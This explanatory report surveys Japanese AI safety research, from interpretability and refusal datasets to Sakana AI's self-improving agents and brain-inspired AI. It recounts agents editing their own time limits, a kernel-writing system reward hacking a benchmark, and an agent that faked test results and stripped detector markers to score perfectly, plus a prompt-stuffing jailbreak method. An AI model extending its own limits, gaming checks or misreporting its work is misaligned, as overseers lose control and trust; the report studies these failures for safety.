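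Naoaki Okazaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo and Masahiro Kaneko of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, gave the invited talk. According to the conference programme, they covered safety training with artificially generated examples, bias in several languages, and ways to detect AI-written text. They also covered membership inference, which means working out whether a model's training data included a particular text. This could reveal, for example, that a developer had trained a model on confidential medical records. Kaneko's slides for a later talk, *日本語LLMのガードレール構築に向けて* (2025), list a new method for membership inference and a dataset of harmful conversations that real users had with language models.

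The second session, "Mechanistic Interpretability", covered a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer models. Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN and the University of Tokyo organised it with Gouki Minegishi of the University of Tokyo, Yosuke Miyanishi of CyberAgent and Yu Takagi of NII.

The session also included work outside safety. Takatsuki and three colleagues studied the Kanizsa illusion, in which people see the edges of a triangle that isn't drawn. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts what it is about to see. According to the talk's abstract, the team found the same illusion in an image model whose signals only travel forwards. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation. The team's tools may matter more for safety than the illusion does. A related paper, *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), adapts a method for reading a model's intermediate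 steps so that it works better on images.

### Learning a task from the prompt

Through in-context learning, a language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Attackers can exploit this, for example by filling a prompt with invented examples of a model answering dangerous questions, so that the real model continues the pattern.

The best-known explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt is the induction head, a part of the network that finds an earlier match for the current word and copies whatever followed it. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and the model later reads "Harry", the induction head finds the first "Harry" and copies "Potter". But Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Induction Heads* that this works only if the prompt already contains the answer. Suppose a prompt pairs "cat" with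 "chat" and "dog" with "chien", then ends with "cheese". The model has to infer that the task is translation into French and supply "fromage", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

Minegishi and colleagues at the Matsuo–Iwasawa laboratory of the University of Tokyo changed a copying exercise from earlier research so that a model had to infer the task before it could answer. They followed the model through training and looked for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular ability. In the older exercise, a circuit called an induction head appears in one step and accuracy jumps. In the new one, they found several phases, with a different circuit in each.

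When a model's score rises during training, the model may have switched from one method to another rather than steadily improved at one skill, and the new method may fail on different questions. A tester who knew which circuit was active could better guess where the model would fail. On slides from the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab, Minegishi describes research on in-context learning as "a step toward predictable & verifiable LLM behaviour". Calling it a step seems about right, since the exercise is much simpler than anything a commercial chatbot does and the same phases may be hard to recognise in a large model.

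### Searching a model for ideas

A single number inside a language model usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses them as "features", each of which ideally stands for one idea that a person can recognise. Let h be the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. In simplified form, a common version calculates

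z = TopK(W·h)

ĥ = V·z

W and V are tables of numbers that the autoencoder learns. W·h gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and the scores are 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 1.9 and 0.1, then z is 0, 3.1, 0, 1.9 and 0. V turns z into ĥ, an approximate copy of the original numbers, and training makes the copy as accurate as possible. Researchers then check which texts activate each feature and name the feature accordingly.

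The autoencoder's copy of the model's internal activity is never perfect, and researchers train the autoencoder only after the model is finished. *TopK Language Models*, by 高橋, 稲葉 and colleagues, explains the problem using the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. If researchers look for one and don't find it, either the autoencoder has missed it or the model doesn't have it. For the same reason, if a safety check found no feature connected with deceiving users, researchers couldn't conclude that the model was honest.

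Two autoencoders trained from different random starting values may find different features in the same language model, which makes it hard to know which features are real. In *MLPの重みを反映したSparse Autoencoderの初期化手法の提案*, 菊谷, 北田 and 原 of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo start the training from the language model's own weights instead. Their autoencoders performed about as well as existing ones and gave more consistent results. The researchers mention the safety of a model's output as one reason for such work.

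To make the TopK models, researchers from Tohoku University, RIKEN and MBZUAI built the TopK function into the output of each layer of the language model instead of using a separate autoencoder. The model therefore has to learn to work with a few active features at a time. Researchers can then read the same numbers that the model uses, and a missing feature can't be caused by an autoencoder error. An earlier RIKEN project led by Inui, a member of the team, had developed a similar component for use at chosen points in a model. The team reports that the new models keep their original abilities.

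If this also holds for much larger models, it would significantly improve safety checks. But a developer has to design the model this way from the beginning, so the method can't be used to examine Claude or GPT as they are now. Researchers also still have to work out what each feature means.

### Do Japanese models think in Japanese?

NII set up its research centre for large language models in April 2024. The education ministry funds the centre's work on the transparency and reliability of generative AI, according to NII-LLMC's *Japanese Symposium on Open Large Language Models*. The centre builds its own models, called LLM-jp, and was also supposed to find out how they work. Oseki (2025) admits in *Elucidating the Principles of Large Language Models* that finding out how they work may have received too little attention compared with model building. The centre therefore created a separate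 working group for it, led by Yohei Oseki of the University of Tokyo.

In a study covered in Oseki's overview, Inaba and colleagues examined how a model becomes bilingual. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on early, middle and late versions of a model and compared the features. The features looked random at first. Later ones responded to a single language, and features that responded to the same idea in both languages appeared only after that.

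The order matters because developers often do much of their safety training in English. Learning to refuse in English will probably help a model refuse in Japanese if it has one feature for bomb-making in both languages, but a model with two separate features may refuse the English question and answer the Japanese one. The study doesn't test refusals, but researchers could use its method to look for such gaps before a model is released. The method requires saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Companies seldom publish these, which is a good reason for a public institute to build fully open models even if they are weaker than commercial ones.

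Ozaki and colleagues, a team with members at NII and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, started from the observation that English words can appear inside Meta's Llama model when it answers in Japanese. If a user asks in Japanese for the Japanese word for "flower", the English word may appear in the middle layers before the model answers 花. Researchers can see this with a tool called the logit lens, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped at a middle layer. Llama learned mainly from English text, so one might expect this hidden English to affect its answers.

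The team tried to disturb the hidden language. In some prompts they repeated an instruction to think in English. In others they told the model it was an American and then asked for the capital of Japan, to see whether it would say Washington. The main question was whether the hidden language affects the output, and Oseki summarises the answer as "no". This is reassuring for Japanese users, but it also means that monitoring a model through its middle layers could mislead, because a word that appears there may have little to do with the final output.

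### Teaching a model to refuse

Sekine leads the centre's safety work. In *大規模言語モデルにおける安全性の実現* (2025), Sekine shows an early LLM-jp model's response to a request for cruel ways to kill someone. The model listed ten, then added that safety must always come first. It refused after training on only 244 examples of safe answers.

Those examples grew into a dataset called AnswerCarefully. The second version has 1,800 handwritten questions with reference answers, 1,464 for training and 336 for testing. They cover 56 kinds of harm, some specific to Japan, such as the "ore-ore" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative who urgently needs money. The answers are meant to be helpful as well as harmless. 鈴木, 勝又 and colleagues found in *AnswerCarefully* that training on the data made a Japanese model's answers safer without making the model less useful on ordinary questions.

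The centre also needed to know how far it could trust automatic scoring by another language model. In *LLMの安全性における大規模人手評価*, 高橋, 鈴木 and 関根 put 183 questions to 12 models and had three experienced people judge each of the 2,196 answers. The team reviewed the cases where the judges disagreed. The researchers argue that no authority can simply decide what counts as a safe answer, because the standard comes from what society as a whole accepts. A score therefore depends partly on who the raters are and when they rate.

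In an automatic test with the same 183 questions, LLM-jp did better than the other Japanese models, but the version tested had been trained on other, similar questions from AnswerCarefully. Two foreign model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-3, also did well, although some of Qwen's answers were in English.

LLM-jp did worse on a test run by another group. In *ステレオタイプを含むプロンプトに対する日本語LLMの安全性の分析*, 中西, 佐野 and colleagues (2025) combined 301 social groups with 12 sentence patterns that invite stereotypes, making 3,612 prompts. The team, from the University of Tsukuba and the Polytechnic University of Milan, gave these prompts to models trained in Japanese, English and Chinese. LLM-jp refused least often and was more likely than the others to give toxic, negative replies. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two tests measure different things and may have used different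 versions of the model, but it shows that a good score on one list of questions is weak evidence of a good score on another.

Researchers can control a model's answers without retraining it. NII planned in 2025 to build a guardrail, a separate program that checks what goes into a model and what comes out. Masaki Inoue and Yuya Miyaoka of Keio University have developed an external filter that steers a model's output towards chosen norms without changing the model. Keio University's *Avoiding AI Blunders* (2026) compares the filter to collision avoidance, the technology that keeps a vehicle away from obstacles. Such a filter is cheaper than retraining and easier to adapt to a particular use, but it works on the output, so it can't correct whatever in the model led to a bad answer.

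A more radical option is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model altogether. Developers normally list what a model should forget, but nobody can list everything that might be dangerous. Sasaki and colleagues, whose work also appears in Oseki's overview, instead list what the model should keep and make it forget everything else. A clinic's booking assistant, for instance, could forget everything it knows about chemistry. Like the electronics firms' quality checks, this approach suits a product with a single purpose better than a general assistant.

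### A test that writes its own questions

A fixed list of safety test questions becomes less useful once developers have seen it. They can train a model on the list, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score well without being any safer. The list also goes out of date as people find new ways to misuse AI. In October 2026, NICT, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet announced that they would deploy an "active evaluation platform" that keeps generating new questions. Two parts of it exist as prototypes, according to 日本時事新聞.

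The first, WISDOM-AR, generates large numbers of risky questions, sends them to a model, then judges the answers and gives reasons. In one trial it asked a publicly available model for a deceptive email in the name of an invented but impressive-sounding organisation. The model wrote a message that could have been used for investment fraud, and WISDOM-AR marked it as likely to cause financial harm.

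The second, WISDOM-CE, looks for contradictions between a model's statements and a large collection of web pages. It detected an error in a foreign model's account of the folk tale of Momotaro, which contradicted the familiar version in which a dog goes with the hero to the island of the ogres. The check depends on the accuracy of the web pages, which may repeat a popular mistake.

It is hard for a language model to generate a question that nobody has thought of, because it tends to produce the most likely text, which is usually commonplace. 鳥澤 (2026), in *NICTの能動的評価基盤について*, illustrates this with an example. NICT asked its own 208-billion-parameter model about the risks of foreign language models and how to counter them automatically. The prompt already contained most of the ideas for an answer, including a theory of decision-making from the American military, and the model produced a plan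 very like NICT's evaluation platform. NICT's solution is to have many different AI systems automatically pass such hints to one another, so that they combine ideas that a single model would keep apart.

The platform will also produce training data to correct the faults it finds. This is efficient, but it carries the same kind of risk as the fixed list, because a model trained on these data may learn to give the answers that the platform's judge approves, including those it approves by mistake. Preferred Networks is also due to supply a future model as a component of the platform, so its technology will help judge both its own products and those of its competitors. Sakura Internet plans to check whether the results are valid and work out how to keep them valid over time. The partners haven't yet said which models they will test, how often, or how much they will publish.

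The communications ministry has asked for about 46 billion yen for fiscal 2027 to develop the platform, more than five times J-AISI's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. The government will decide on the request at the end of 2026. NICT also began a joint project with SB Intuitions in February 2026 on making strong Japanese models safe.

### Deception, oversight and loss of control

NICT's plans do mention loss of control. 鳥澤 shows a scenario, generated by the combined systems, in which AI acquires something like human emotions and may cause society to collapse. When asked why, the system answered that AI would want to preserve itself and would attack people. NICT hopes to use such scenarios to foresee risks and write new test questions.

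A question of this kind would show how a model talks about rebellion, which it could easily have learned from science fiction. To find out what the model would do, testers would have to run it as an agent with real tools and a task, tell it that somebody was about to shut it down, and watch how it acted. The NICT prototypes judge text, so they would need considerable changes to run such a test.

The working group at NII studies interpretability tools and the effects of different kinds of training. Researchers could also use these tools to study deception, for example by comparing a model's features when it makes an honest mistake with its features when it says something it has the information to know is false. Oseki's plans for the group mention image and reasoning models, but not deception. Tohoku University's division for AI and society includes alignment among its aims but lists no papers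 on it.

Overseeing stronger models means checking the work of an AI that is more capable than the people or programs checking it. NII's human raters could judge answers about fraud or violence because they understood the subject. They would have found it harder to judge a subtle flaw in a long program, and an automatic judge has a similar problem if the model under test is much more capable than it is. NICT's model is the largest the laboratory has described for the platform, but Sakura Internet hopes to test foreign models as well as Japanese ones, and some of those may be able to write harmful answers that the platform can't recognise.

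## What safety research do Sakana AI, NTT and other AI developers do?

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that builds AI systems to do research, has published several accounts of its systems getting around limits and tests that its researchers set. These incidents are more directly relevant to loss of control than most Japanese work on language models. But the company didn't announce a research group whose work includes AI safety until November 2026, and it appears to have no public policy on dangerous capabilities. A research group at the telecommunications company NTT uses methods from physics to study how neural networks acquire abilities. Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions, which train Japanese language models, do safety work with NICT.

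### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in 2023. *Sakana* means fish, and the company's guiding idea is that intelligence comes from groups, like a school of fish, more than from one huge model. Its main products coordinate or retrain other companies' models. At a symposium in October 2026, Sakana AI (2026) announced that it would also train its own models from scratch. It hopes to release a small one in spring 2027.

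*The AI Scientist* (2024) presents a program that uses language models to carry out a machine-learning project and write it up. Sakana AI developed it with the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia (UBC). Suppose a researcher gives it a description of a problem and the code for a small image-generating model. It then works through these steps:

1. **Idea.** A language model proposes changes to the code that might improve the images, and explains why they might work.
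2. **Code.** It writes one of these changes into the program.
3. **Experiment.** It trains the old and new versions, compares them, and revises the code in the light of the results.
4. **Write-up.** It makes graphs and tables and writes a paper with an introduction, a description of the method and a list of references.
5. **Review.** A language model assesses the finished paper as a conference referee would.

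Published descriptions disagree about the last step, automated peer review. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes it in the system, while *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), which compares several such programs, lists the AI Scientist as having no integrated review. The difference may be in what counts as review, since a program can grade a finished paper without using the grade to improve it.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) replaced the fixed sequence with a tree search. The program tries several versions of an experiment, continues from the promising ones and abandons the rest. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major AI conference, and *Nature* published an article on the whole project in March 2026, according to Sakana AI. Workshops are usually easier to get into than their host conferences, so the acceptance is better evidence that the program can do competent research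 than that it can make discoveries.

Sakana AI put the cost of the first version of its AI Scientist at about $15 a paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment, found mixed results despite the bold claims, and noted that the most positive reviewers had relied on the company's information without trying the system. The blog post *Danger AI Scientist Danger* argues that mediocre papers are useful mainly because people learn from writing them, so a machine that produces thousands is worth little unless somebody can pick out the good ones.

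### A time limit that the program could edit

During testing, Sakana AI's AI Scientist began to change the limits on its own experiments, according to the company's account quoted in *Research AI system attempts to modify experiment code to extend runtime* (Edwards, 2024). In one run, the program edited its code so that the script kept restarting itself. It also tried to give itself more time to work on a problem.

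The program had permission to edit the experiment's code, its task was to finish the experiment, and a longer time limit is one way to finish, so nothing it did requires a wish to escape. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes this view of a similar incident and concludes that "computers do what you tell them, not what you want." In that incident, an OpenAI model got a file by hacking its testers' badly configured computer.

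That explanation of the cause is fair, but the incident still wasn't harmless. According to *AI Finds A Way*, The AI Scientist ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do to the computer around it, and each run had a fixed time limit. A time limit is a simple form of human control, and a program that can edit the limit is no longer under that control. The limit is reliable only if the agent can't change the software that enforces it.

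### Fast programs that skipped the work

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that perform basic calculations on Nvidia's chips. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard software library.

Some of the gains were false. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels, and the system turned out to have cheated the evaluation. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. For example, if a test checks only the answer and the time taken, a kernel that reuses an answer left in memory by an earlier calculation will look correct and extremely fast.

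Sakana AI apologised to its readers. In a statement at the top of the updated article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company acknowledges that the system had also found other ways to exploit the benchmark. By then the company had closed many of the loopholes and was revising the paper and its results. Its chief executive later discussed the mistake in an interview, and the company published a progress report on a more robust benchmark. Sakana AI corrected the mistake promptly and publicly, but only after an outsider pointed it out. The company should have checked its results more closely before announcing a hundredfold gain over software that many engineers have tuned.

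*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies the same failure across three leading models and thousands of attempts, including some to speed up kernels. The researchers hide a set of realistic tasks from the agent. If its score rises on the visible test but not on the hidden tasks, the agent has probably learned to exploit the test.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who became Sakana AI's chief scientific adviser in 2026. A Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to a useful AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Most of the team worked at UBC, some of them also at Sakana AI.

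The machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round produces a new agent:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature, such as a tool that replaces a few words in a file instead of rewriting the whole file.
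3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates the new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
5. Working agents join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents. The machine discards any agent that can no longer edit code.

These numbers are for SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects. The team also used Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They ran the machine for 80 rounds on each benchmark, then moved the best agents to other models and tasks.

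| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, same model as in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

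The archive was useful because some low-scoring agents led to better ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. When the team kept only the latest agent, one bad change made further progress harder. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. That last result is the best evidence that the machine improved its ability to improve itself.

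The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy. The gap probably arose because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Any selection by test results has this effect on a small scale, and it is related to reward hacking but milder.

The machine was also "self-improving" only in a narrow sense. It changed the tools and working methods around a language model, but not the model itself or the rules for choosing parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred significant model usage fees. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a later system by Zhang and colleagues, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself.

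### The perfect score was the false one

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent whose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to fabricate tool use. In one log, the model wrote that six software tests had passed, although it had never run them. The false results became part of the text the agent worked from, so it continued as if its code had passed.

The researchers tested whether the machine could stop the model from imitating tool use. They made every real tool use leave a special marker in the log. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. Each agent's score was averaged over three SWE-bench tasks.

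After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting a claimed tool result when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

The comment in its code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which a programmer might do to tidy the code. So the case doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone. But the selection process favours high scores regardless of intent, so here it would have favoured the agent that had disabled the test.

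Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents. They report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the functions, but don't say by how much. Hiding the functions evidently wasn't enough, because the agent could still edit the log that the functions relied on. A safer design would record tool use outside the agent's code.

Sakana AI emphasises that its researchers caught the problem quickly because the archive keeps every change. This is an advantage over training a neural network, which changes millions of numbers that nobody can read. But somebody still has to read the code, which is feasible with 150 agents and one suspiciously perfect score, but much less feasible with a system that produces thousands of long programs with plausible scores.

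### Does open research on self-improvement reduce the risk?

Self-improving AI is one of Sakana AI's main research areas. In June 2026 the company opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab to use AI to redesign how AI is developed. Sakana AI argues that a country with modest computing power can compete if its systems learn from few attempts. For example, its ALE-Agent won a programming contest with 804 human participants, using about $1,300 of computing. The lab also builds on DiscoPOP, a method invented and coded by a language model for training models on human preferences, which shows that automated research can contribute to alignment methods as well as capabilities.

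Shortly before the lab opened, Anthropic warned that people could lose control if AI systems advanced their own development faster than institutions could react, and it favoured a coordinated slowdown at the frontier, according to heise online's *AIs that program themselves*. Cheap self-improvement might make this problem worse, because governments know whom to watch if only a few companies with enormous data centres can do it, but not if a university can. Both the benefit Sakana AI hopes for and the danger critics fear depend on the cost coming down. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms* calls the idea plausible but unproven, and no contest result shows whether such methods can replace large data centres.

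Zhang and colleagues reply that researchers should study these systems openly while they are still weak. Their agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and little network access, and the only part of themselves they could change was their Python code. People monitored the changes and could restore earlier versions. The team didn't deploy the agents in real software development. They argue that the same process might also improve safety if the score rewarded safe or transparent behaviour.

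The case of the missing markers partly supports them. It gave other researchers a concrete example, with the code, of an agent disabling the test used to evaluate it. But the researchers put much more effort into measuring programming ability, with two full benchmark runs, than into studying the fault, which got a case study on three tasks. They also acknowledge that their work stays within safe limits partly because current models are limited. That protection weakens as models improve. The best agent's SWE-bench score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% when the researchers changed only the underlying model to a newer one. They planned to release the code with a sandbox switched on by default, but somebody else could switch it off.

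The argument for openness would be stronger if the lab studied safeguards as thoroughly as performance. The company has promised to publish negative results and to build in safeguards that others can verify. It lists three failures from its own experience: systems that drift into unfamiliar territory, changes that pass tests but fail in use, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these the central engineering problem of self-improvement.

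### Sakana AI's safety group and policies

On 20 November 2026 Sakana AI (2026) announced a Security Research Group under Akihiro Umegai and David Ha. Most of its plans concern cyber defence, such as agents in different organisations that warn one another of attacks. The group will also study the security and safety of AI itself, beginning with the agents that defenders use. Its questions include how to limit an agent's authority to its task, how to trace why it acted, and how to check an automatic repair against criteria that the automation can't rewrite (Sakana AI, 2026).

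Sakana AI's Security Research Group is too new to have a track record. *Member of Technical Staff (Security Research Group)*, a job advertisement, describes it as a "founding-stage" team and invites senior researchers to help set its agenda. The company says the group is independent of its business, although one of the group's two leaders is the company's chief executive. This independence matters most when the group evaluates Sakana AI's own products. One such product, Fugu-Cyber, coordinates several models for security work. It scored 86.9% on the CyberGym benchmark, which Sakana AI considers comparable to the scores of leading specialised models. The group has promised to test such products under the same conditions as other companies' tools.

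Sakana AI's *Usage Policy* (2026) governs what customers may do with its services. The company's *Defense Policy* commits it to technical and contractual measures against the autonomous use of lethal force. That commitment became more important on 27 November, when Sakana AI founded a subsidiary for defence and intelligence work.

A policy on dangerous capabilities specifies which abilities a developer will test for, such as help with a biological weapon, and what result would delay or stop a release. No headline on Sakana AI's blog up to November 2026 announces such a policy. The Security Research Group is still working out its policy for releasing research findings. For now, it intends to publish benchmarks and defensive guides but withhold material that attackers could use directly. These principles don't cover when a model would be too dangerous to sell, a question that will become more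 pressing if Sakana AI trains powerful models of its own.

### How networks acquire abilities: research at NTT

NTT Research, the company's laboratory in California, set up its Physics of Artificial Intelligence group in 2025 under Hidenori Tanaka. The group studies neural networks somewhat as a physicist studies an unfamiliar material, by building a simple version, controlling the conditions and looking for regular behaviour. Two earlier papers by Tanaka and colleagues show how this approach could help with safety.

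Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained image-generating models on simple shapes that differed in properties such as colour and size. They left some combinations out of the training images, then asked the models to produce them. Success on a new combination depended on the product of the model's success rates on each property, so steady improvement on individual properties can look like a sudden jump in the ability to combine them. For example, if a model gets shape, colour and size right 50% of the time each, it will get all three right in 12.5% of images (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). At 80% each, the figure is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%.

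A tester who measures only whether a model can complete a long cyberattack might see repeated failures and then a sudden success. Measuring each stage separately would give earlier warning. But the tester has to know what the stages are, which is easy for coloured shapes and harder for an attack that nobody has tried.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can gain an ability before ordinary requests can bring it out. For example, a model might learn from pictures of large red, large blue and small red objects, and then have to draw a small blue one. At a certain point in training, the model failed when the researchers asked for the new combination in the normal way, but succeeded when they altered its internal activity directly.

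If large language models behave similarly, a safety test that relies on questions may miss abilities that a more skilful user could draw out. Red teams already have reason to suspect this, and the experiment provides a clear case in which researchers could check. But the experiment used small models and artificial images, and the researchers only hypothesize that the result extends to other generative models.

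NTT also sells a Japanese language model, tsuzumi. NTT's paper on relative density ratios could help developers train such models more reliably on human preferences, but it is about training stability, not dangerous abilities.

### Preferred Networks, SB Intuitions and the missing commitments

Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions work on more immediate problems. Preferred Networks is a partner in NICT's platform for generating risky questions, and SB Intuitions has its own safety project with NICT. This work should reduce harmful answers in Japanese, but it doesn't commit either company to hold back a model with dangerous abilities.

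Many foreign developers have made a public promise of that kind. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came too close to posing them. The signatories included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, but no Japanese company. NTT, Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions may have internal rules or have adopted policies since. Their models have also been less capable than the American ones that prompted the agreement. Sakana AI has less of an excuse, because its Fugu-Cyber draws on other companies' models and, Sakana says, already performs like the leading specialised systems.

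## What is whole-brain-architecture research, and how do its authors think about safety?

Most AI developers in Japan now work with language models. Whole-brain-architecture researchers have instead tried to build general AI, which can solve problems its designers didn't foresee, by copying the brain's layout. They expected the result to be easier to understand than other AI and hoped to share it with everyone. They are still far from building a working whole brain. Hiroshi Yamakawa, the approach's main advocate, has since turned to studying how people could live with AI systems they can no longer control.

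### From a seminar to a non-profit

Yamakawa took a doctorate in the early 1990s on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and then joined Fujitsu's laboratories. In December 2013 he, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuuji Ichisugi of AIST held the first open seminar on whole brain architecture. One visitor the following year was the chairman of Dwango, which runs a video-sharing site. Dwango also organised matches between professional shogi (Japanese chess) players and computer programs, and the chairman had watched the professionals gradually lose their lead. In October 2014 the company opened an AI laboratory under Yamakawa as a long-term investment. Yamakawa gives this account in the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), an interview about general AI.

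The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) followed in August 2015. Arakawa and Yamakawa describe it in *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* as a non-profit that runs seminars and programming events, writes teaching material and develops shared software. Yamakawa directed the Dwango laboratory until March 2019 and still chairs WBAI. In 2017 WBAI's official goal was general AI by about 2030, the average of estimates from the people involved. In a survey around 2011, Yamakawa had guessed 2023.

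### Why start from the brain?

In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) argues that developers should look for designs that resemble the brain, because it is an existing example of general intelligence and its anatomy can narrow the search. Nobody knows which combination of learning methods would produce general AI, and there are far too many to try. For example (the numbers are not Yamakawa's), if each of ten modules may or may not send signals to each of the other nine, there are 90 possible links and 2<sup>90</sup> wiring plans, more than 10<sup>27</sup>, even before anybody decides what the modules should do. If brain anatomy settled 70 of the links, about a million plans would remain.

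This helps only if developers can find a good design in that small region. The brain had to fit into a skull and run on very little energy, limits that don't apply to a data centre. Yamakawa accepts that general AI need not resemble a brain, but he presents a brain-like design as a milestone that many researchers could agree on, so that they could combine their work. Language models have since become the most capable general-purpose systems, and their developers used no map of the brain, so the brain's layout was not the only way to narrow the search and so far hasn't been the quickest.

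### From a map of the hippocampus to a program

Few people know enough about both neuroscience and programming to turn thousands of papers about the brain into software, so WBAI divides the work. Specialists prepare a "brain reference architecture", a standard description of the brain's wiring and what each part might compute, and programmers build from it.

The hippocampal formation, a group of brain regions involved in memory and navigation, is a good example. One of its tasks is path integration, or tracking position by adding up movements. A rat that runs three metres east and then four metres north from its nest in the dark can then run the five metres straight back.

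Researchers start by collecting published findings on which groups of neurons send signals to which others, then map them as a network. The smallest unit on the map is a cluster of neurons of the same type in the same place. A map of only whole regions would be too vague to build from, and one that included the chemistry inside each cell would be too complicated to run. The map relies mainly on human data for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but often on monkey and rodent data for other regions, so Yamakawa describes the data as "chimeric".

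Researchers then propose a function for each part. Neuroscientists usually do this by recording neurons and looking for a match with something outside the brain. That is how they found place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. But in most of the brain, the signals are too mixed to match with anything. Yamakawa's method starts from the wiring and what the region does as a whole. For path integration, researchers first confirm that some program could turn the region's inputs, such as speed and direction, into its output, a position. They then divide this job among the circuits in as many ways as they can think of, and reject the divisions that contradict findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. The first diagram made this way placed path integration in the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus.

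The method can cover almost the whole brain, because anatomists know most of its wiring at this level of detail. But the same wiring could support several functions, and a diagram that contradicts no known finding may still be wrong. Yamakawa calls the diagrams hypothetical for this reason, and wants WBAI's database to accept rival diagrams that meet a minimum standard.

Programmers then turn the diagram into software, first giving every component a fixed rule, such as "add this movement to the last position". Once the components work together, the programmers replace them one at a time with components that learn. Yamakawa recommends this order because learning components often behave in ways their designers didn't expect, and the difficulty grows quickly when a system has several of them.

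Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa applied WBAI's format to the hippocampal formation in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021). A generative model of this kind estimates something that can't be observed directly, such as its position, and predicts sensory input from that estimate. It also uses the actual input to improve the estimate. The researchers had to work out which anatomical structures should make the predictions and which should improve the estimate.

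Finally, developers test how closely the program resembles the brain. Yamakawa lists four kinds of test, which the table applies to a navigation program.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Structural similarity | Do the modules connect in the same way as the circuits on the map? |
| Functional similarity | Does each module do what the diagram requires, at the right moment? |
| Activity reproducibility | Do the signals inside the program resemble recordings from real brains? |
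| Performance | Can the whole program find its way? |

Developers could also disable a module and see whether the program fails in the same way as a person with damage to that region.

A second program, for remembering where things happened, would use some of the same circuits. Since both programs follow one map, developers could see which modules correspond and merge them, though this was still a plan in 2021. Yamakawa hopes merging will let a system apply what it learned from one task to another, which single-task programs do badly.

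### What WBAI has built

By 2021 WBAI had a prototype database, a tool for viewing the map and software for running many modules together. Researchers had made diagrams for path integration and for the signals between areas of the neocortex, and were working on eye movements. Yamakawa set four milestones: a wiring map of almost the whole brain, a diagram of functions for the same area, a program that covers all of it, and a virtual environment in which developers could test the program and search for general AI. The 2021 paper describes parts of the first two milestones.

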